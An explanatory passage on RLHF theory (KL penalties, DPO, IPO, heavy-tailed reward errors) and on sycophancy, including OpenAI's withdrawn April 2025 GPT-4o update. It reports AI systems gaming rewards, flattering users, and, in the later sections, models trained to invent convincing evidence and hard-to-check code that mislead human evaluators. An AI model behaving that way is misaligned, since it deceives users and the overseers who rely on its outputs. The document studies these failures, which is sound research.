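All of these language-model experiments used models rather than people as the final judges. Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's reward model, Aouad and colleagues used a newer and larger one, Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4, and Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model and a PaLM 2 model. The curves therefore measure how far one model drifts from another, which may differ from how far it drifts from what people want.

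For the riddle about the sponge, the gold reward scores the pothole (0.55) higher than the sponge (0.48), so drawing 30,000 responses instead of 10 counts as an improvement. Most people who know the riddle would say the sponge is the better answer.

If the gold model and the proxy share a weakness, an optimiser can exploit it and raise both scores while people's approval falls. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on the gold model's labels and used the same kind of network for both, so some shared weaknesses are likely. The gold model may also give a low score to an unusual response that people would have liked. Human approval could therefore peak earlier or later than the gold score.

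Gao and colleagues list the gap between labels and human intentions as the main limitation of their work. Replacing the gold model with people would narrow this gap but not close it, because people can also be fooled. They mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

Eisenstein and colleagues cite evidence that judgements from models like PaLM 2 correlate well with human ones. But their 25 reward models also matched human judgements at similar rates, and the differences between them became apparent only when optimisation selected for responses they scored differently.

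## The penalty for moving away from the starting model

As the first section explained, RLHF developers typically maximise the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The penalty changes which behaviour is optimal. Without it, any policy that always gives a top-scoring response is optimal. With the penalty, only one policy is optimal. It still gives every response that the reference policy gives, but some more often and others less often.

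### An exact optimum

For a given prompt, take the reference policy's probability for each response, multiply it by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z} \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. If we put that in place of $r(y)$ in the objective, the reference policy cancels and leaves

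$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only for $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimum, and the formula also shows how far any other policy falls short, as completing the square did for the heating controller. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same policy with calculus and uses the curvature of the penalty to show that it is unique.

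The derivation requires $Z$ to be finite. A cap on response length guarantees this, and so does an upper limit on rewards, which Fan assumes. Without either, whether $Z$ is finite can depend on $\beta$. Suppose the reference policy writes a response of $n$ sentences with probability $1/2^n$, and the reward is $n$. Each extra sentence multiplies the corresponding term of $Z$ by $e^{1/\beta}/2$. If $\beta$ is 2, this factor is 0.82, so the sum is finite and an optimum exists. If $\beta$ is 1, the factor is 1.36, so the sum is infinite and the objective has no finite maximum.

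For an example with a finite sum, suppose a model writes one of three condolence notes:

| Note | Reference policy | Reward | Optimum at $\beta = 1$ | Optimum at $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases | 0.70 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.0001 |
| Warmer | 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.002 |
| Excellent | 0.05 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.998 |

Always writing the excellent note would earn the highest average reward, 3, but it would move the policy 3.0 nats from the reference. At $\beta = 1$, the objective would therefore be only 0.004, less than the 0.40 from leaving the model unchanged. The optimum gives 0.87.

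### What the optimum depends on

At $\beta = 1$, the optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds between two notes by the odds that a person prefers one to the other under the Bradley–Terry model. The excellent note's reward is 3 higher than the stock note's, so people prefer it by about 20 to 1. The reference policy favours the stock note by 14 to 1, so the optimum favours the excellent note by about 1.4 to 1. At $\beta = 0.25$, the preference odds are raised to the fourth power before they are multiplied. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches a policy that always gives the top-scoring response, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches the reference policy.

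The starting model matters as much. If the reference policy wrote the excellent note once in a thousand times, and the stock note correspondingly more often, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ would write the excellent note 1.4% of the time instead of 42%, even though people's preferences would be the same. If the reference policy never wrote the excellent note, no finite reward could make the optimal policy write it.

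Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, because $Z$ grows by the same factor as every term. Multiplying the scores does change it, since doubling them has the same effect as halving $\beta$. In the earlier example of the spreadsheet formula and the condolence note, the unknown multiplier for each prompt mattered only because one model couldn't give both new answers. With a KL penalty, it matters even for a model that can. If the scores for a prompt are close together, the optimal policy stays near the reference policy on that prompt, whether the answers are about equally good or the raters were inconsistent.

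Developers choose $\beta$, the weight on the penalty, by trying several values and seeing which gives a good model. The comparisons don't determine it, because nobody who asks for a condolence note cares how many nats separate the chatbot from its earlier version. The engineer with the heating system also had to choose a weight, but she could ask the people in the house how much warmth was worth to them and look up the price of energy.

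### The reference policy as a prior

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities given evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula is better understood this way. The reference policy is the prior, the factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. The odds calculation for the two notes is then an ordinary Bayesian update.

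Korbak and colleagues think this explains the penalty better than reinforcement learning does. Maximising reward alone collapses a language model onto its top-scoring text, and they cite cases of lost variety in translation, summarisation and dialogue. They argue that this collapse would be wrong even if the reward were perfect, because a language model should produce a range of texts. They concede that a user may want only the best version of a translation, but argue that a full distribution still shows how uncertain the model is.

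The penalty doesn't guarantee much variety, though. At $\beta = 0.25$ our optimum is almost as collapsed as it would be with no penalty. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a recent finding that common combinations of reward and penalty have concentrated optima, so the penalty alone does not preserve the reference policy's diversity.

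It is also unclear what belief the prior expresses. The reference policy learned from internet text and contractors' demonstrations, so its probabilities reflect how often people write something rather than which response is best. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of people hold. A model should know about the misconception but shouldn't state it as fact in half of its answers, so a policy that closely imitates what people write would be a poor prior for what is true.

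Even with a good prior, it would be odd to act by sampling from the posterior. A doctor who gives one illness a probability of 42% and two others 29% each compares the consequences of each treatment and picks one, rather than choosing at random in those proportions. Sampling makes more sense if the aim is to reproduce a population of good texts, which is closer to what Korbak and colleagues are trying to do.

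More data doesn't weaken the starting model's influence the way it weakens a prior's in ordinary Bayesian inference. A thousand more comparisons make the estimated rewards more accurate, but the optimum for our three notes settles at 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42 and stays there unless the developer lowers $\beta$. The bound of Aouad and colleagues from the last section gives a reason to lower it, since more comparisons can support a larger divergence.

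The prior may also count twice. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that raters tend to favour responses that language models already find likely, even when the responses are equally correct. Suppose our three notes are equally good, but raters choose the stock note over the warmer one 74% of the time because it sounds familiar, and their other choices follow the reference probabilities in the same way. At $\beta = 1$, the optimum is then proportional to the square of the reference policy, and the stock note's share rises from 70% to 88%.

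Korbak and colleagues call their proposal preliminary and say that it offers little guidance on choosing training settings. Rafailov and colleagues give a more practical justification for the penalty, which is that the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from. This justification doesn't require the reference policy to represent any belief. But it supports staying close to the responses people compared, which means staying close to the reference policy only if those responses came from it.

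### Training a policy directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which earlier sections mentioned, uses the formula in reverse. Rafailov and colleagues start from the expression for the reward in terms of its optimal policy:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Nobody can compute $Z$ for a language model, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z$ is the same in both, so it cancels. The developer can then fit the policy itself to people's choices by minimising

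$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the response the person chose and $y_l$ the one she rejected. This is the ordinary reward-model loss with the log ratios in place of the scores. For the three notes at $\beta = 1$, the log ratios at the optimum are −0.87, 0.13 and 2.13, which are the rewards 0, 1 and 3 with 0.87 subtracted from each.

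The method also needs no reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that it matched or improved on standard RLHF in summarising and single-turn dialogue. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, it loses no generality, because every reward function corresponds to some policy, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt.

Any policy that gives some probability to every response is the exact optimum of the penalised objective for the reward $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$. The untrained reference policy is optimal for a reward of zero everywhere, and a model that had learned to insult the bereaved would be optimal for some other reward. Calling a trained model optimal therefore means little unless something other than the model determines the reward. In DPO, only the comparisons do this, and they can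 leave the probability of an unseen answer completely undetermined, as the last section described.

### When one answer always wins

The penalty can also stop working altogether. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider a case where people always prefer one answer to another. The Bradley–Terry fit then requires an infinite difference in reward, as with the ten unanimous raters and their robot clips, so $\pi^*$ never gives the less preferred answer, however large $\beta$ is.

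A small sample of people is often unanimous, even though people in general seldom are. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first of two answers, and the reference policy gives both equally often. If the data match this split, the optimal policy gives the first answer 80% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 53% of the time at $\beta = 10$. If the developer asks only three people, there is a 51% chance that all three choose the first answer, and the optimal policy for those data never gives the second answer at either setting. Most datasets have only one comparison per pair, so every sample is unanimous.

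Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that this affects standard RLHF less because its reward models don't fit the data fully. For the ten unanimous raters, one penalty on large scores left the preferred answer's score 4.7 above the other's. If the reference policy is evenly split, the optimal policy gives the preferred answer 99% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 72% at $\beta = 5$, so $\beta$ has an effect again. DPO skips the reward model and loses this protection, though a developer can still stop training early.

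The deeper cause is that the Bradley–Terry score is the logarithm of the odds, which has no upper limit. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.6% adds about as much reward as raising one from 50% to 73%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose using the win rate itself as the reward, and call this identity preference optimisation (IPO). If the starting model gives two answers equally often and the first always beats the second, the first wins 75% of the time against a randomly drawn answer (counting a draw against itself as half a win), and the second wins 25% of the time. Their rewards differ by 0.5, so the optimal model gives the first answer 62% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.1$.

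IPO has an optimum that $\beta$ controls even when the preference data are unanimous. But IPO rewards an answer according to its average win rate, which is another form of its Borda count, so the reward still depends on which other answers people see.

### A penalty that made no difference to quality

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument concerns the optimum, whereas Gao and colleagues measured what the penalty did during training in their experiments with gold and proxy rewards. They trained policies with several penalty strengths and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner, much as stopping the run early would.

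The penalty did raise the *proxy* reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. The formula gives a reason to expect this, because $\pi^*$ has the highest proxy reward among all policies with the same divergence from the reference, and the gold reward doesn't enter the calculation. Because of the wider gap, Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their other reinforcement learning experiments, so the curves in the last section come from policies trained without one.

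They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the settings of their training algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation). PPO already discourages each update from moving the policy far from its recent version, which slows the policy's drift from the starting model. This indirect penalty seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than the explicit one, and they don't know why.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

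A KL penalty makes a large change in behaviour expensive, but a rare one can be very cheap. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how much damage this allows when a reward has a heavy tail. A reward $X$ is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

so that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Incomes and city sizes are often like this, while heights are not.

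Suppose the reference policy produces a response with a proxy reward above $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, for large $x$. A new policy behaves like the reference except that it produces these high-reward responses with probability $10/x$, which adds at least about 10 to its average proxy reward. If $x$ is 1,000, the new policy produces them 1% of the time and its divergence from the reference is 0.08 nats. If $x$ is a million, it produces them once in 100,000 times and the divergence falls to 0.00015 nats, but the gain in average proxy reward is still at least about 10.

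Kwa and colleagues prove this in general. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any reward target and any positive KL limit, some policy exceeds the target on average while staying below the limit. If the extreme scores are errors, people gain nothing from such a policy, because nearly all its responses are the same as before. If the reward were normally distributed, the same 0.00015 nats could raise the average by at most about 0.02 standard deviations.

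Heavy tails also make $Z$ infinite for every value of $\beta$, so the penalised objective has no finite maximum. This can't happen to a model with a limited response length, but Kwa and colleagues still count such a model's reward as effectively heavy-tailed if its scores get large enough and follow a heavy-tailed pattern over the range they cover. An optimum exists in that case, but it can still be a policy that people wouldn't want.

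The theorem has a counterpart for light-tailed errors. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value is light-tailed with no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty enough makes the optimal policy's true value arbitrarily high. Whether a KL penalty protects against errors therefore depends heavily on how the errors are distributed.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot were close to a bell curve. Its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a much less realistic starting policy. The researchers also searched for very high-scoring texts with a method designed for attacking language models. The best text they found was so improbable that giving it 1% of the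 time would have moved the chatbot 13 nats away from the starting model and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

These results suggest that the two models' errors are light-tailed, although a score's tail isn't direct evidence about its error. The hopeful theorem also requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think that in practice they probably aren't. The overrated long answers in the last section are an example. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

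Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training would find these low-penalty policies. They are more worried about what happens when developers adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target, as many do. They argue informally that once the proxy reward is very large, a policy can stay within the divergence limit and gain more by letting ordinary answers get worse than by exploiting errors less often.

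### A stricter penalty

If KL divergence charges too little for rare responses, developers could use a measure that charges more. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, recommend the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2$$

Always giving a response that the reference policy gives once in a million times costs 13.8 nats of KL divergence, but about 500,000 on this measure. In the heavy-tailed example, the cost of gaining 10 stays at about 50 instead of falling towards zero. (If extreme scores were somewhat more common, with probability $1/x^{1.5}$, even this cost would vanish.)

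With this penalty in place of the KL term, the ratio of new to old probability rises in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially, and responses with low enough rewards drop out. For the three notes, the optima are:

| Note | KL, $\beta = 1$ | Chi-squared, $\beta = 1$ | KL, $\beta = 0.25$ | Chi-squared, $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.0001 | 0 |
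| Warmer | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Excellent | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.998 | 0.50 |

If the excellent note really is excellent, the stricter penalty only makes the model less likely to write it. The penalty helps if the score of 3 is a mistake, which is more likely for a response that people rarely saw.

Huang and colleagues make this precise with a coverage coefficient, the average of $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over the responses that a policy gives. The coefficient is 20 for a policy that always writes the excellent note, and a million for one that always writes the one-in-a-million response. A low coefficient means that the data cover the policy well. For standard methods, the number of comparisons needed to come close to a good policy typically depends on the worst-covered policy the model could adopt, because an error about that policy can lead the optimiser to it. With the chi-squared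 penalty, the number depends only on the coverage of the good policy. The guarantee also means that the trained model is never much worse than the reference policy. The guarantee assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.

Their algorithm, χPO, combines both penalties by changing one line of DPO. It replaces the logarithm of the ratio $z = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ with $z + \log z$. Making a response 1,000 times as likely then corresponds to a reward of about $1{,}007\beta$ instead of $6.9\beta$. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that over-optimisation is partly caused by algorithms that don't make full use of the comparisons they have.

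The practical benefit is less certain. Huang and colleagues tested χPO against DPO on summarising, but Çağatan and Akgün report in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) that they couldn't reproduce the results.

### Removing the starting model

Çağatan and Akgün studied the opposite change, which drops the reference policy and rewards the model for being unpredictable. Their objective adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, and has the optimum

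$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)/\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')/\alpha}}$$

This is the earlier formula with a reference policy that gives every possible response the same probability. The optimum no longer depends on the starting model, but most possible responses are gibberish, and only the reward model can now make them unlikely. Suppose there are $10^{47}$ gibberish responses with a reward of −10 and one excellent response with a reward of 3. The excellent response is more likely than all the gibberish combined only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.12. A starting model used as the reference policy would already give gibberish a low probability.

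Çağatan and Akgün show that adding a length correction and a fixed margin between the two answers to this objective gives SimPO, a successful relative of DPO that uses no reference policy. They also tried the objective in reinforcement learning, training models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate that worked well with a KL penalty, all three models over-optimised quickly. At lower rates the smallest model trained stably, but it did about as well without the entropy term. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not improve on its starting point at any setting.

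They suggest that a KL penalty pulls the policy back more strongly the further it drifts from the starting model, whereas an entropy bonus rewards unlikely responses wherever the policy has drifted. When they penalised entropy instead, the smallest model stopped over-optimising, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not. SimPO may avoid the problem because it learns from a fixed set of responses.

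Each result comes from a single run on one task, with GPT-4o-mini as the main judge. Still, the KL penalty was clearly useful here. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. A developer who doesn't know when to stop may gain a lot from a penalty that keeps the policy at a reasonable distance from the starting model.

### The model that training produces

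The formula for $\pi^*$ describes the best policy for the stated objective, but a trained model can be far from it. Fan notes that practical algorithms such as PPO optimise approximations of the objective and may not reach the closed-form optimum. According to Korbak and colleagues, the network may not even be able to represent that optimum. They distinguish between choosing the wrong target and failing to reach the chosen one.

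Sampling can also keep training from reaching the optimum. Suppose a fourth condolence note has a reward of 6, and the reference policy writes it once in a million times. At $\beta = 0.25$ the optimal policy writes it 76% of the time. But reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model produces, and a run that samples a few thousand notes will probably never produce this one. The trained model would then settle near the optimum for the other three.

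A search too weak to find the fourth note deprives people of an excellent note if it deserves its score of 6, but protects them if the score is the reward model's error. The same applies to stopping training early. A developer who stops when people's ratings begin to fall may end up with a better model than the one that maximises her objective. She is then choosing the model by those ratings, and the objective only determines which models she has to choose from.

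Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training a system on reward doesn't generally make reward its goal. A reward changes the network so that some behaviour becomes more likely, and the resulting system may have a different goal or no particular goal. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For example, an agent trained with rewards for eating pizza might pursue pizza rather than reward.

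In CoastRunners, circling the lagoon earned the boat more points than finishing the race, so training made circling more likely. If someone had then removed the points from the lagoon and switched off training, the boat would presumably have kept circling, since nothing would have changed its policy. A reward optimiser would instead have looked for points elsewhere.

Turner added a note in 2023 that the argument concerns a particular family of algorithms, which includes PPO and so covers much of RLHF. A forum post that asks *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The post asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter. The case for gwern's view is clearest for systems that plan by predicting each option's reward and choosing the option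 with the highest.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "target". PPO adjusts the policy to raise the reward, so reward is the algorithm's target, but the trained policy doesn't necessarily represent reward or try to get it. The difference is clearer in DPO, which has the same optimum as RLHF when the Bradley–Terry model holds but never gives the policy a reward during training.

Best-of-n uses the reward model every time someone enters a prompt, so it would start choosing different responses as soon as the developer replaced that model. A policy trained with PPO would stay the same until the developer retrained it.

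## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and preferences that change

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The people who tried it before the release had seemed to like it, so a behaviour that scored well with people failed the test of validity, in a product with 500 million weekly users. The case also bears on stability, because people who use a chatbot every day may come to want different things from it.

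OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced the withdrawal of the update and attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more detail about the training. Sycophancy here means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

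### Several rewards in one total

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models on several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The signals and their weights determine which answers score highest.

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT keeps from earlier conversations) and newer data. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

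An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose two answers have these rewards:

| Answer | Primary reward | Thumbs reward |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 10 | 2 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 |

At first, the primary reward has all the weight. Three changes to the training then each shift 15% of the total weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The candid answer scores higher than the flattering one after the first change (8.8 to 6.45) and the second (7.6 to 6.9), but lower after the third (6.4 to 7.35). A developer who tested each change alone would see the candid answer score higher every time.

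### Good numbers and a few uneasy testers

Before a release, OpenAI runs a model on fixed sets of prompts, which it calls offline evaluations, and checks its safety. Experienced staff also talk to the model to see how it behaves. Finally, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their use of the product with those of users on the existing version.

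The offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance. The company released the update based on the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

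OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as the company had intended. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, add an optional trial phase for some updates, and publish known limitations. In its first post, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of personalities.

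### What one withdrawn update can show

The case is good evidence that approval in a short test can be a poor guide to whether a model is fit for release, but much weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI said only that each change "may have played a part", and it didn't publish the reward, the weights or an experiment that removed one change at a time. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, or how close the trained model came to the optimum of its reward.

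User feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching over the weekend when it decided the update had failed, so the case does not show that such feedback is useless. People may enjoy one flattering answer and still object to a chatbot that flatters everybody, but a thumbs-up records only that they liked the answer.

The boat in CoastRunners also scored well while failing at its task, but its failure was easier to notice. Anyone watching could see that the boat was on fire, while a user whose chatbot has just praised her business plan may not know that anything is wrong.

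### Do people prefer agreement?

Well before the update, researchers suspected that human feedback encouraged sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To test whether people prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They used those features to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely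 to be preferred.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. On 266 common misconceptions, the model preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the user to a brief correction 95% of the time. The comparison favoured the agreeable answers, because another preference model had picked each one from 4,096 attempts, while the corrections came with no explanation. When the correction explained the error, the model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeable answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

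Optimising against this preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. But using the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so the preference model can't have been its only source.

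*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger analysis, suggests that the bias in human choices is modest. Agreeing with someone is a fault only if their claim is wrong or needs qualification, so the researchers had an AI grader judge both how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of the 299 examples checked.

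The table shows how often the response people preferred was more or less agreeable than the one they rejected. The last three columns give the difference in percentage points.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Less agreeable | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
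| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. The Anthropic data fit that conclusion, since most of the preference for agreement there is for agreeing with claims that deserve it. The data from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, fit it poorly. Voters there favoured agreement most strongly when someone made an invalid claim about morals or relationships.

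The study also didn't train a model on these choices, and even a small average preference can matter after training. If most of the claims in a dataset are valid, the reward model may learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with invalid claims.

### Approval without correctness

Sycophancy is hard to measure when nobody knows the right answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs, and a full set of tests determined whether they were correct.

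The researchers then paid people to judge the outputs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more when they were right and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task | Reward in training | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
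|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model of Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions | Model of people's judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the second row, the readers ended up doing worse than random guessing. After training, the models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. One faulty program passed every test the student wrote but only 27% of the full tests, compared with 58% for the original model's attempt at the same problem.

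The evaluators weren't careless, since the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds on average against 540. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness rose and wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

These results concern small models and people in a hurry, and a reader with an hour would presumably catch more errors. The programming reward was also a written rule that the researchers designed to imitate how the students checked programs. An explicit reward can therefore also teach a model to mislead people, if it rewards passing the checks they are likely to make.

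This is worse than the over-optimisation in the experiments with gold rewards, where a proxy's score rose while the judge's score fell. Here the human judges also approved more often, so a developer who watched only their ratings would have had no reason to stop training.

### Advice that people like

Most questions about a quarrel with a sister have no verifiable answer, but researchers can measure how advice affects the person who receives it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

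People who talked to the agreeable version felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. In a second experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. The effects on their views were larger, and the agreeable reply again got better ratings.

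Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* under the same title, with a further experiment on 801 people. Telling participants that a reply came from a person or an AI made no significant difference to its effect on their judgement or willingness to make amends.

The second chatbot in the live experiment had instructions to find fault, so the experiment compares agreement with disagreement and doesn't show how people would rate a balanced answer. The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts for that experiment, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. The imagined conflicts are clearer on this point, because online readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the live experiment, the researchers measured intentions immediately after the conversation, not whether anyone later apologised.

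Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 chatbots affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 posts from a forum where readers had decided that the writer was at fault, the chatbots sided with the writer 51% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the forum's verdicts probably reflect American norms, but a chatbot that sides with the writer in half of these cases offers little independent judgement.

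### Agreement that depends on the user

By October 2026, the newest measurements covered models such as GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to invite inappropriate agreement, such as support for a false claim. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across the models.

The researchers then added a one-paragraph profile of the user before each message, as a chatbot with a memory might. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. A long conversation about science and maths lowered the rate by 1.5 points, so the length of the added text didn't cause the increase.

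The profiles describe invented people, and real memories are less complete, so these figures don't measure how often chatbots are sycophantic in use. They give some support to OpenAI's suspicion about memory. They also complicate the idea of splitting users into groups and giving each group the answers it prefers, because a system with information about a user's beliefs can use it to agree with her when it shouldn't. Sycophancy was about twice as common when the user seemed closed to disagreement.

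### When the system changes what people want

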